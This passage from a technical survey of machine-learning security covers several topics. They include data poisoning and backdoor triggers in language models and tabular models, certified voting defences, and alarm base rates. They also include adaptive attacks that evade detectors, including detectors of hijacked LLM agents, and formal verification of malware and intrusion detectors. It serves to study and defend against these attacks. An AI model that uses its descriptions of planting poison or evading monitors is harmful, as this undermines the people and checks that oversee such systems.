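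An attacker can also scatter the poisoned documents across many websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines comments posted on public web pages and estimates that 0.13% of them would end up in a training set. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the set would take about 190,000 comments, which automated posting could produce. If a defender groups the data by website, almost no group needs to contain more than one poisoned document. Testing the groups would also require retraining a large language model for every website.

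Vetting each batch of data before adding it to the rest has a different weakness. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that poison can be harmless until it is mixed with clean data. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset.) A model fine-tuned only on their poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. When those examples made up a fifth of a larger, otherwise clean set, the rate rose to 16% when the trigger was present. Their explanation is that a model cannot learn to distinguish the trigger from the task while the two always occur together, and the clean examples separate them. The study used small models and purpose-built datasets, but its result favours testing a source together with the rest of the data, as the IBM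 filter does.

Provenance records remain useful after an attack succeeds. *Poison Forensics* (2021) traces a model's error on an input back to the training points responsible. Defenders can then use the records to find who supplied those points.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do not try to find the poison. They limit how much of the final answer it can reach:

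1. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns a training point into a number, assigns each point to one of k parts. The number depends only on that point, so adding or removing other points cannot move it.
2. A separate model learns from each part. The order of the data and the random seed are fixed, so the same part always produces the same model.
3. All k models classify the input, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number in the list of classes wins.

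Inserting or removing one training point changes one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote on a road sign, with 620 for Stop, 300 for Yield and 80 for other signs. In the worst case, each change moves a vote from Stop to Yield and narrows the gap by two. The gap is 320, so after 160 changes the classes tie at 460 each. If Stop comes first in the list it wins the tie, and the answer is safe against 160 changes. If Yield comes first, the answer is safe against only 159. In general, the number of changes that class c withstands is

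ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over j ≠ c of (n_j + [j < c])) / 2⌋

Here n_c is the number of votes for the winner and n_j is the number for another class j. The square bracket is 1 if class j comes before c in the list and 0 otherwise, and the outer brackets round down. If Yield comes first in the list, the formula gives (620 − 301)/2 = 159.5, which rounds down to 159.

Altering an existing point counts as two changes because it removes the old version and inserts a new one, which may land in a different part. The 620 votes therefore protect against 80 altered pictures, or 79 if Yield comes first.

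Even if the collection already contains up to 159 pictures added by attackers, the vote gives the same answer as it would have given without them. This also holds for an input that contains a trigger, so the defender can protect individual predictions from backdoors without the much harder task of proving that the finished model has none. As with other certificates, the certified answer can still be wrong.

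### The price in accuracy

Each model is trained on only a small share of the data, which lowers its accuracy, and the vote makes up for only some of that loss. The last column of the next table gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of all test pictures are still correctly labelled and certified.

| Training pictures | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
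|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 39,209 German road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 German road signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

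Digits are easy enough to learn from 20 examples, so a vote among many models works. The photographs are harder, and the best guarantee for them covers nine changes in 50,000 with 70% accuracy, while ordinary networks get well over 90% right. Adding models raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half the number of models, but past some point the models become too weak to agree. On the road signs, going from 50 models to 100 left each model about nine pictures per type of sign, and the guarantee fell from 20 changes to four.

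*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this trade-off is close to unavoidable. It conjectures that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence trained on N examples can withstand many more than N/n poisoned ones. Voting comes within a constant factor of that limit if the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as the best learner.

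The defence loses far less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels, because all the models can share features learned from the whole set of pictures without using the labels. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi classified 89.0% of the photographs correctly and certified half of them against 392 changed labels. The guarantee would not hold against an attacker who could add pictures, because the shared features depend on every picture in the set.

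### Tighter certificates

The vote count assumes that one poisoned point always flips a model's vote, which is too pessimistic for a robust model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change in each part of the training data to flip the vote of the model trained on it, then finds the smallest total number of changes that would alter the outcome. On the photographs, ten models were certified against a median of 219 changed labels, while 1,000 models of the same type were certified against 173. So a defender may be able to train a hundredth as many models and get a better guarantee.

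Neither figure beats the 392 from 2020, even though the new median is an easier measure because it counts only correctly labelled pictures. The new method does better at the extreme. With a single model, it certified some pictures against up to 1,000 changed labels, while a vote among 1,000 models cannot certify any picture against more than 500. However, the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones.

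Other researchers analyse training itself, without splitting the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes limits on how far poison could push a model's parameters; its method is sound but not complete. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a method that is both sound and complete for ordinary training procedures. Exact analysis takes a lot of computation. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) shows that finding the smallest number of label changes that flips a prediction is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, which are among the simplest models in use, so no known method is fast in every case. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier exact method for neural networks could handle only a few hundred training points.

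Splitting training data is especially awkward for networks of accounts or documents because it cuts the links between them. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), splitting the labels of a citation network into 100 parts reduced accuracy to just over 20%. A training method that fills in missing labels raised it to between 70% and 80%. When the attacker could change both labels and links, the researchers could use only about ten parts and certified almost nothing against even one change.

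### Votes among language models

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied the vote to an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, versus 0.3 for a single model.

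Real attacks may do much less damage than the theoretical worst case. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the examples used to teach models which answers people prefer, far more than a vote of 20 models can be certified to withstand. The attack's highest success rate was 48.9% against a single model and 5.7% against the vote. However, they used an existing attack, and an adaptive attacker might do better by spreading the poison evenly over the 20 parts of the data.

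All 500 copies of the tool-choosing model started from the same pretrained model. If that model already contained a backdoor of the kind that Hu and colleagues planted, every copy could inherit it and vote for the attacker's choice. Extending the guarantee to pretraining looks infeasible at present. To certify an answer against 250 inserted documents, at least 500 models would have to agree, each pretrained on a separate part of the text. If they split the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, each would get about 520 million. By the same rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a 26-million-parameter model, 500 times smaller than the original.

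Reliable provenance records can strengthen a voting defense by letting the defender assign whole sources, instead of single points, to the parts of the training data. A compromised source then controls at most one vote, however much poisoned data it supplies, and the certificate gives the number of compromised sources the defense can tolerate. Levine and Feizi did not test this, because they split their images by pixel values. Assigning data by source would suit a company that buys from a few hundred suppliers, but would add little protection against an attacker who posts 250 poisoned comments on 250 websites.

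### Poisoning rows that a model reads at prediction time

Some newer models need no training on the defender's own data. A tabular foundation model, already trained on many tables, receives a set of labelled example rows together with the row to classify, and uses the examples to predict that row's label. An attacker who can alter the examples can therefore poison the model without waiting for anyone to retrain it.

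Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a backdoor attack on two collections of network traffic, one of them from household devices infected with botnet software. They gave 2,000 example rows to two models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, and asked them to label 1,000 other rows as harmless or malicious. To plant the backdoor, they added a trigger to some example rows and labelled those rows harmless. Then they added the same trigger to malicious traffic.

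| Attack on the example rows | Measure | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in 10 of 2,000 rows, general traffic | Triggered malicious rows passed as harmless | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| The same, household devices | Triggered malicious rows passed as harmless | 100% | 99.7% |
| False labels at the 20% level, general traffic | Accuracy on ordinary rows | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| Real rows chosen to mislead, 20% of the set, general traffic | Accuracy on ordinary rows | 99.6% | 99.7% |

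Both backdoored models still labelled more than 99.8% of ordinary traffic correctly, even with a fifth of the rows poisoned. However, the standard trigger raised selected features to ten standard deviations above their average, which a simple range check should catch. The researchers also did not show that real traffic could carry the trigger.

The last row of the table is a null result. The attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows to include, and picked those most similar to the opposite class. Accuracy did not fall systematically on either collection, even for the tenth of test rows closest to the other class. This is somewhat reassuring for a defender who can guarantee that rows and labels are authentic but cannot guarantee who selected them. But Nassiri and colleagues tried only one way of choosing rows, and all the models were almost perfect on both collections,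 so a harder task might give a different result. Their conventional model, XGBoost, resisted the backdoor completely, but only because they had trained it on clean data.

Both defences should take less computation here than with a conventional model. The defender can test a source by removing its rows and rerunning the model without retraining, although a trusted set that lacks the trigger would still miss the backdoor. For voting, the defender could split the 2,000 rows into 40 tables of 50, each producing one vote. Ten altered rows count as 20 changes, so a unanimous verdict of "malicious" would survive them if ties also count as "malicious". Any feature scaling would have to use only the rows in each table, because an average over all 2,000 would let one poisoned row influence every vote. Nassiri and colleagues did not test either defence, and it is unclear how accurate the models would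 be with only 50 examples.

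## Setting the alarm threshold and testing against an attacker who knows the check

Attacks are usually far rarer in service than in the experiments that test a check, so a larger share of alarms in service are false. Suppose a check detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless inputs. If it examines 1,000,000 inputs, of which 10 are attacks, it will catch about 10 attacks and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 5,000 is genuine.

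### Rare attacks and false alarms

The precision of a check is the share of its alarms that are genuine:

precision = π · D / (π · D + (1 − π) · F)

Here π is the share of inputs that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. When attacks are rare, precision depends almost entirely on F. In the example, raising detection from 99% to 100% would add a tenth of a genuine alarm on average. Lowering the false alarm rate does much more:

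| False alarm rate | False alarms per million inputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of them produced by two intrusions. Even with perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 0.001%, only two-thirds of the alarms would be genuine. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggest that most people lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings are false.

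A defender who cannot lower the false alarm rate can sometimes check only those inputs among which attacks are more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a check that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest interactions. Its precision is 8.3% if one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, but 47.6% if one in 100 is. Checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, may produce a similar increase in the attack rate.

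### Why a high AUC can mislead

AUC does not depend on how rare attacks are, and it averages over every threshold, including many nobody would use. For example, two detectors can both have an AUC of 0.75. With detector A, half of the attacks score higher than every clean input, and the rest have the same score distribution as clean inputs. With detector B, half of the clean inputs score lower than every attack, and the rest have the same score distribution as attacks. At a false alarm rate of 0.001%, A catches half of the attacks and B catches 0.002% of them.

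Real detectors show a similar gap. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested programs that search a language-model agent's recorded actions for signs that an attacker has redirected it. They set the threshold of one detector, which had an AUC of 0.879, to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. At that threshold, only 7.6% of its alarms would be genuine if 2% of sessions were attacks, compared with about 80% if half were. In the 11 published evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

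To set a threshold, the defender runs the check on clean inputs held out from training and picks the score that only a tolerable share of them exceed. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each class that the classifier reports. The target false alarm rate was 5%, and the rate on new pictures was between 5.1% and 5.6%. Confirming a much lower rate takes much more data. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001%, a defender needs about 300,000 clean inputs with no false alarms.

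Those inputs also have to include the awkward cases that will come up in service, such as a speed limit sign that a road crew has put up near a junction. In the test by Abbasi and colleagues, the detector's precision varied between 3.9% and 11.7% with the share of harmless sessions that looked suspicious.

### Combining several frames

A car's camera records the same sign in many frames, so the car could wait for several alarms before it reacts. Suppose a check raises a false alarm on 1% of clean frames. If errors in different frames were independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million.

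Errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, because whatever confused the check in one frame is usually still there in the next. Suppose half of the false alarms come from scenes that trigger the check in every frame, like the road crew's sign. The chance of three in a row is then about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times higher than if the errors were independent, and waiting for ten frames would not reduce it. The defender should therefore measure false alarms on whole recorded drives instead of multiplying single-frame rates. Evidence with different weaknesses helps more than extra frames. For example, a map that lists the temporary sign would remove the false alarm.

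The opposite rule, raising an alarm if any frame looks wrong, catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. With independent frames and the same 1% false alarm rate per frame, 26% of clean 30-frame sequences would set off an alarm. Adding detectors can have a similar effect. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a group of detectors for AI-generated images had 9.4 times the false alarm rate of a single detector. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of the group's alarms would be correct, compared with 57% of the single detector's.

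### What the system should do when the alarm goes off

Whether a low precision is acceptable depends on what each response costs. Responding pays off on average when

precision × loss prevented > cost of one response

Suppose a bank calls the customer back whenever its check raises an alarm. Each call costs $5, and stopping a fraud saves $50,000. Even the check with 50,000 false alarms for 10 genuine ones would be worth having, because $250,000 of calls would prevent about $495,000 of fraud. This assumes that staff still listen carefully after thousands of needless calls, which is doubtful. An alarm that triggers hard braking on a motorway must be far more precise, because the braking can itself cause an accident.

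A mail server can reject a suspicious input by holding the file back, but a moving car has to do something, so it needs a fallback that is safe whichever reading of the input is correct. For example, it can slow down when a sign could be either Stop or Speed Limit 45. The fallback should not depend on the disputed evidence. If the alarm concerns the camera picture, the car can use a map for the sign and LiDAR for obstacles.

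Asking a person to review alarms works only if there are few enough to examine each one properly. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses a waiting-time policy, which specifies when to respond, as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting is safe only if the attack does its harm slowly. For the same reason, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action comes before the first alarm.

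An attacker may also want the alarm to go off. A sticker on a road sign that makes every passing car brake does damage even if no car misreads the sign. A burst of false alarms can wear out the staff before the real attack, or lead them to switch the check off. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

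Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, measured this problem on simulated robots. The robots' software predicts what the cameras will see next, and a safety gate can stop the robot if the prediction looks corrupted. When the researchers attacked the gate, the share of tasks completed fell by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on its false alarm setting. Without the gate, attacks on the prediction hardly mattered to a robot that kept reacting to new camera pictures. Its success rate fell from 97.8% to 96.6%. For that robot, the gate was a bigger weakness than the one it protected. (Robots that choose their actions by comparing predictions are much more vulnerable, so a gate may still be worthwhile for them.)

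### How earlier defences failed their tests

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three attackers: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew it completely, and one who knew its design but not its parameters. One detector caught 98.5% of ordinary attacks on handwritten digits. An attacker who knew it completely succeeded every time, and the average size of the image change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

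Another of the ten detectors shows why one failed attack proves little. It ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and raised an alarm if the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with 60% of attempts still detected. Their program could not balance fooling the classifier with evading the detector, because the detector's score changed on a very different scale from the classifier's. They then had the program fool many fixed versions of the classifier at once, and 98% of attempts succeeded. They rated this detector highest because on colour photographs it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, although people still could not see them.

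By 2020 most designers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still defeated all 13 defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). One was a consistency check for speech recognition, which transcribed the opening part of a recording separately and compared the result with the start of the full transcript. The two agree for an ordinary recording, but an alteration designed for the whole recording often stops working when the recording is cut short.

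The check's designers had tried to fool the transcriptions of the full recording and its opening part together, with limited success. Tramèr and colleagues altered recordings so that the model transcribed the whole as a chosen phrase and the opening part as the start of that phrase. Because the check cut each recording at a random point, they optimised for cuts at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Every attack worked, and the median change to the sound was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the check.

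### A protocol for adaptive testing

The attacker's program should search the perturbation set for an altered input x′ that minimises

L_model(x′) + λ · L_check(x′)

The first term is small when the model gives the answer that the attacker wants, and the second is small when the check finds nothing wrong. The weight λ sets how much the program cares about avoiding the alarm. A fair test goes like this:

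1. Fix the threshold on clean data and let the attacker know it.
2. Run the ordinary attack, with λ at zero, for comparison.
3. Put the complete check into the second term. If the program cannot calculate how each pixel affects some part of the check, replace that part with a smooth approximation, or use an attack that needs only the check's outputs.
4. Try many values of λ, several starting points and more than one kind of attack program. If the check has several parts, give them separate weights.
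5. Score each input by the attack that does best on it. If one attack succeeds on half of the inputs and another on the other half, the defence has failed on all of them, although the average is 50%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends this scoring, and a new adaptive attack after any change to the defence.
6. Run a separate attack whose only aim is to cause false alarms.
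7. For each λ, report how often the model was wrong without an alarm, and how much damage those undetected errors did.

An adaptive attack probably has a fault if it does no better than the ordinary one. The same is true if it fails when it may change the input without limit, since the attacker could then replace the input with a genuine example of another class. The street-scene test that compared two models broke the third rule, because its attack targeted only a stand-in for the check.

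Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to report the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%. The more recent *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the attack's success rate along with the defence's effects on honest users: how much useful work the system still does, how often it requests human approval, and how much computing the defence takes.

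*Learning to Verify* is an example of honest reporting. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a second network on attacks aimed at both it and the classifier, and raised an alarm when the second network gave little support to the classifier's answer. They then attacked this detector and four older ones directly. Of the attacks that fooled the classifier, 97% to 100% got past the older detectors and 51% to 57% got past the new one. On one set of small photographs, the new detector's AUC was 0.79, and it caught 21.5% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. When they measured the size of a change in a way that let the attacker alter a few pixels a lot, 96% of attacks on the same photographs got through.

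Language-model agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues wrote could not be automated because each defence needed its own. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the papers and code of published defences and asked them to write attacks. In the published version, the agents together broke 37% of the defences in their original code and 87% of versions rewritten to be easy to analyse. Models have improved much since then, so a defender should expect attackers to have this help and should use it first.

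### Turning a detector into a classifier

Evaluators can also judge a detection claim without running any attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that, given enough computing power, anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier.

Suppose that a detector withstands changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value. That means it labels the clean picture correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every picture within 8 steps of it. The new classifier withstands changes of up to 4 steps and works as follows:

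1. It runs the detector on the picture it receives. If the detector accepts the picture, the classifier gives the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches all pictures within 4 steps for one that the detector accepts, and gives that picture's label.

The search always succeeds, because the clean original is at most 4 steps away and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different picture first, but that picture is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original, so any label the detector gives it is correct. The search is hard to compute, because even for a colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels, the number of pictures to search has more than 2,900 digits.

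A detection claim at one distance therefore implies a classification claim at half that distance, and researchers know much more about what classifiers can do. To make the comparison, Tramèr used a lower limit on the share of inputs that a detector handles correctly under attack:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean inputs)

One detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which imply a classifier with at least 56% accuracy under attack at half the attack distance. The best known classifier managed 10% at that distance. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of their designers had tested only fixed attacks. The new detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far easily passes this comparison, since its figures on small photographs imply about 30% accuracy at half the distance, where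 classifiers had already reached 79%.

The theorem does not disprove a strong claim, since unlimited computing power might make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts this because robust classifiers seem to lack training data rather than computing power. Certified results also fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 steps, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8 steps.

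The proof requires a measure of distance in which two changes of size 4 never combine into a change larger than 8. The usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not have this property, so the theorem does not apply to patches. The theorem also counts a rejected attack as a success for the defence, so it does not account for attackers who want to force a rejection.

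A strong claim for a check is less surprising if the check uses a map that the attacker cannot alter. The implied classifier can use the map too, and we would expect a classifier with a reliable map of road signs to be hard to fool. But if the context comes from the same altered picture, as it did for SCEME, Tramèr's suspicion of strong claims applies in full.

### When evading the check costs the attacker something

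The robot study by Chen, Ji and Guo includes a detector that was harder to evade without loss. The attacker alters the camera picture to spoil the software's prediction of what the robot will see. Damage is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the spoiled and the normal prediction, so 0 means no change. The detector uses the part of the prediction model that removes noise, and measures how strongly it would correct the finished prediction. A natural-looking prediction needs little correction. The researchers then added the detector's score to the attack, with these average results over four tasks:

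| Weight λ on evading the detector | Damage | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

At the largest weight, the attack did less than a quarter of its original damage, and Chen, Ji and Guo conclude that the defence holds. But their figures support a weaker claim. At a weight of 2, the AUC was already well below 0.5, so attacked predictions usually looked more normal than clean ones. The attacker had no reason to raise the weight further, and at 2 the attack still did 56% of its original damage. It is also unclear how damage of 0.156 would affect a robot's work, because the researchers did not run these evasive attacks on robots carrying out tasks.

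Still, the attacker lost almost half of the damage, whereas the umbrella attack on drones evaded PercepGuard with almost no loss. The difference is probably whether a harmful result can also look normal. The umbrella makes the box around the person shrink, just as it does when someone walks away, but spoiling a robot's prediction tends to make it look unnatural, which is what the detector measures. An attacker could avoid this by steering the prediction towards a different but realistic scene. Chen, Ji and Guo tried that in eight tests, and the predicted pictures still showed the original scene.

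A designer can look for this weakness before running any attack by asking which harmful results would fit the evidence perfectly. Malware that needs a script to do its harm cannot remove the script, so a detector that looks for the script makes evasion much harder. A scene check does little to hinder an attacker who makes a model read a stop sign as Yield, because a yield sign also fits a crossing. When such a result exists, the designer can add evidence that would contradict it. For the drone, that could be a direct measurement of the distance to the person, which an umbrella pattern made to fool the camera should not change.

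## Stating the property to be proved for a malware or intrusion detector

A detector that has withstood many adaptive attacks may still fail against a better one. A proof rules out such failures for every input it covers, but someone must first specify those inputs and the correct output for them. This is harder for files and network traffic than for road signs, because a detector's numerical inputs only roughly describe the underlying file or connection.

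### Why nobody can prove "detects malware"

A property needs a pre-condition that a verifier can evaluate. For the claim "this detector catches all malware", the pre-condition would have to be a formula that is true of every malicious file and false of all other files. Nobody has such a formula, and if someone did, they could use it as the detector instead of the model.

According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), the same obstacle affects neural networks in general. The inputs a model meets in use are a small part of all possible inputs, and usually nobody can define that part precisely. Researchers therefore prove narrower statements. Some, like local robustness, rely on a distance between inputs, some must hold for all inputs, and others depend on what the inputs mean. For example, the field's oldest test problem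 is a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, and one of its properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

### Local robustness for malware

For a malicious file with feature list m, the natural property is

for every x in A(m): N(x) = malicious

Here N(x) is the detector's answer for feature list x, and A(m) is the set of feature lists an attacker could give file m without breaking it. If A(m) leaves out a change that attackers can make, the proof does not cover that change. If it includes changes that nobody can make, a good detector may fail because of them.

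Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Case Study* that the choice of set makes a large difference. They trained small networks on 2,381 features of about 134,000 programs, and all the networks were about 99% accurate. They then ran two verifiers on 100 test files, allowing each feature to change by a fixed percentage of its range. The table gives the better verifier's result.

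| Features that may change | Largest change, as a share of the range | Proved robust, no hidden layer | Proved robust, 16 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,381 | 0.1% | 19% | 34% |
| 34 counts and 5 continuous measures | 0.1% | 96% | 100% |
| 34 counts, such as imported libraries | 1% | 68% | 92% |
| 5 continuous measures, such as the randomness of the bytes | 10% | 56% | 82% |

Robinette and colleagues sensibly left out most of the features, since a yes-or-no feature cannot change by a thousandth. But the 39 features in the second row do not include a program's recorded size, which changes when an attacker appends bytes to the program. The 96% therefore does not cover that attack, which is one of the easiest to carry out. Some limits are also too small to be meaningful. In the researchers' example, a feature that ranges from 3 to 567 may change by at most 0.56, so if it is a count,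 it cannot change at all.

Only about 43 of the 100 files were malicious. For the others, a proof shows that small changes will not make a harmless program look malicious, which helps with false alarms but not with evasion.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of one of the two verifiers and a malware benchmark based on more realistic changes. In the benchmark, attackers append harmless bytes or modify sections of the file that the computer does not execute.

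Robinette and colleagues also tested networks that identify a program's malware family from a picture of the program with one grey pixel per byte. When each pixel could change by up to 3 steps, they proved between 62% and 82% of 125 pictures robust, depending on the network and verifier. Results varied widely between families. At 2 steps, one verifier proved all five pictures of one family robust for every network, and none of the five from another family, although the second had twice as many training examples.

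It is hard to say which attacks these results on pictures of programs rule out. Adding 1 to a byte of machine code can turn one instruction into another, so two programs with almost identical pictures may behave differently. An attacker who appends a large block of harmless bytes also changes the whole picture, because the software shrinks every program to 64 by 64 pixels.

### Properties that cover every input

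Certificates for 100 test files do not extend to a file that someone writes next week. Malware changes quickly, and an attacker can deliberately start from an unusual file. For this reason, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, proved properties over all possible inputs. They built detectors for web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers, for Twitter spam accounts and for spam links. Each detector gives an input x a score F(x), and a score of 0 or more means malicious. The properties must hold for every pair of inputs x and x′:

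| Property | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | x′ differs from x only in having a larger value of feature j | F(x′) ≥ F(x) |
| Stability | x′ differs from x only in feature j | −c ≤ F(x′) − F(x) ≤ c |
| High confidence | x has a probability of at least 0.98 of being malicious, and x′ differs only in features that are cheap to change | F(x′) ≥ 0 |
| Redundancy | The same, but the changes stay within one group of cheap features | F(x′) ≥ 0 |
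| Small neighbourhood | No feature differs by more than ε standard deviations | −cε ≤ F(x′) − F(x) ≤ cε |

Monotonicity protects against attackers who hide malicious content among harmless content. If every feature counts something and the score can never fall as a count rises, adding content never makes a file look safer. However, the detector then cannot use any content as evidence that a file is harmless.

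If c is 0, the stability property makes the score independent of feature j, which security researchers call non-interference. A designer can achieve this by leaving the feature out, so a proof is mainly useful for a model that somebody else built.

Chen and colleagues chose the direction of each monotone feature by considering how much the feature would cost to fake. They collected 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts from an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, while those with longer names cost $298. Accounts with more followers also cost more. They therefore required the score never to fall as the name gets longer and never to rise as the number of followers grows. An attacker can still buy an account that looks less suspicious on these features, but has to pay more for it.

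Ordinary training rarely produces a model with such properties. Chen and colleagues used a set of if-then rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. A verifier looks for a pair of inputs that breaks a property. In the paper's example, the rules rated a page with three background threads as less suspicious than the same page with one. The training program then adjusts the rules so that the pair no longer breaks the property, and the cycle repeats until the verifier proves that no pair does.

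| Detector | Ordinary model: attacks caught | Ordinary model: false alarms | With all properties: attacks caught | With all properties: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining pages, 7 features | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Spam accounts, 15 features | 87.0% | 2.3% | 81.6% | 2.4% |

Chen and colleagues call the effect on performance modest, which is fair for spam accounts. For mining pages, however, the false alarm rate rose about tenfold, which would matter a great deal in a browser that checks millions of pages. Training also took much longer, with a median of 25 minutes for mining pages, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with about a minute for ordinary models.

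How much these proofs guarantee depends on the constants. With the usual logistic formula, a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. For spam accounts, ε was 0.1 and c was 50, so the small-neighbourhood property allows the score to fall by 5 when every feature changes by a tenth of a standard deviation. That drop would lower an account's probability of being spam from 0.98 to 0.25.

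For mining pages, the stability limit was so tight that the high-confidence property held only because it never applied. Each of the seven features could change the score by at most 0.1, so changing all of them could change it by at most 0.7. If such a detector classes even one page as harmless, every page must score below 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67. No page can then reach the probability of 0.98 at which the high-confidence property applies.

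The guarantees for spam accounts also assume an attacker who makes limited changes. The redundancy property covers changes within only one of four groups of easily changed features at a time. It does not cover a spammer who changes features in two groups, such as the number of tweets and the share of tweets with links.

### A property for a flood of web requests

The properties above limit how a score may change, but they do not describe any particular attack. *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) defines properties that do. Its detector reads the size, direction, timing and control flags of a connection's first ten packets, as well as the protocol and the time since the last connection between the same two computers.

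One attack floods a web server with requests that look normal individually. The property for it has this form:

for every x: V(x) ∧ H(x) ∧ R(x) ∧ D(x) ∧ S(x) ∧ t(x) < β ⇒ N(x) = malicious

The sign ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The parts are:

- V(x): every feature lies within its valid range.
- H(x): the connection opens with a normal TCP handshake, the three-packet exchange that sets up a connection. The packets are 52 bytes out, 52 bytes in and 40 bytes out, with the correct flags.
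- R(x): the next two packets are a web request of ordinary size and a 40-byte acknowledgement.
- D(x) and S(x): the delays between packets and the packet sizes are within normal limits.
- t(x) < β: the time since the last connection between the two computers is below a limit β.

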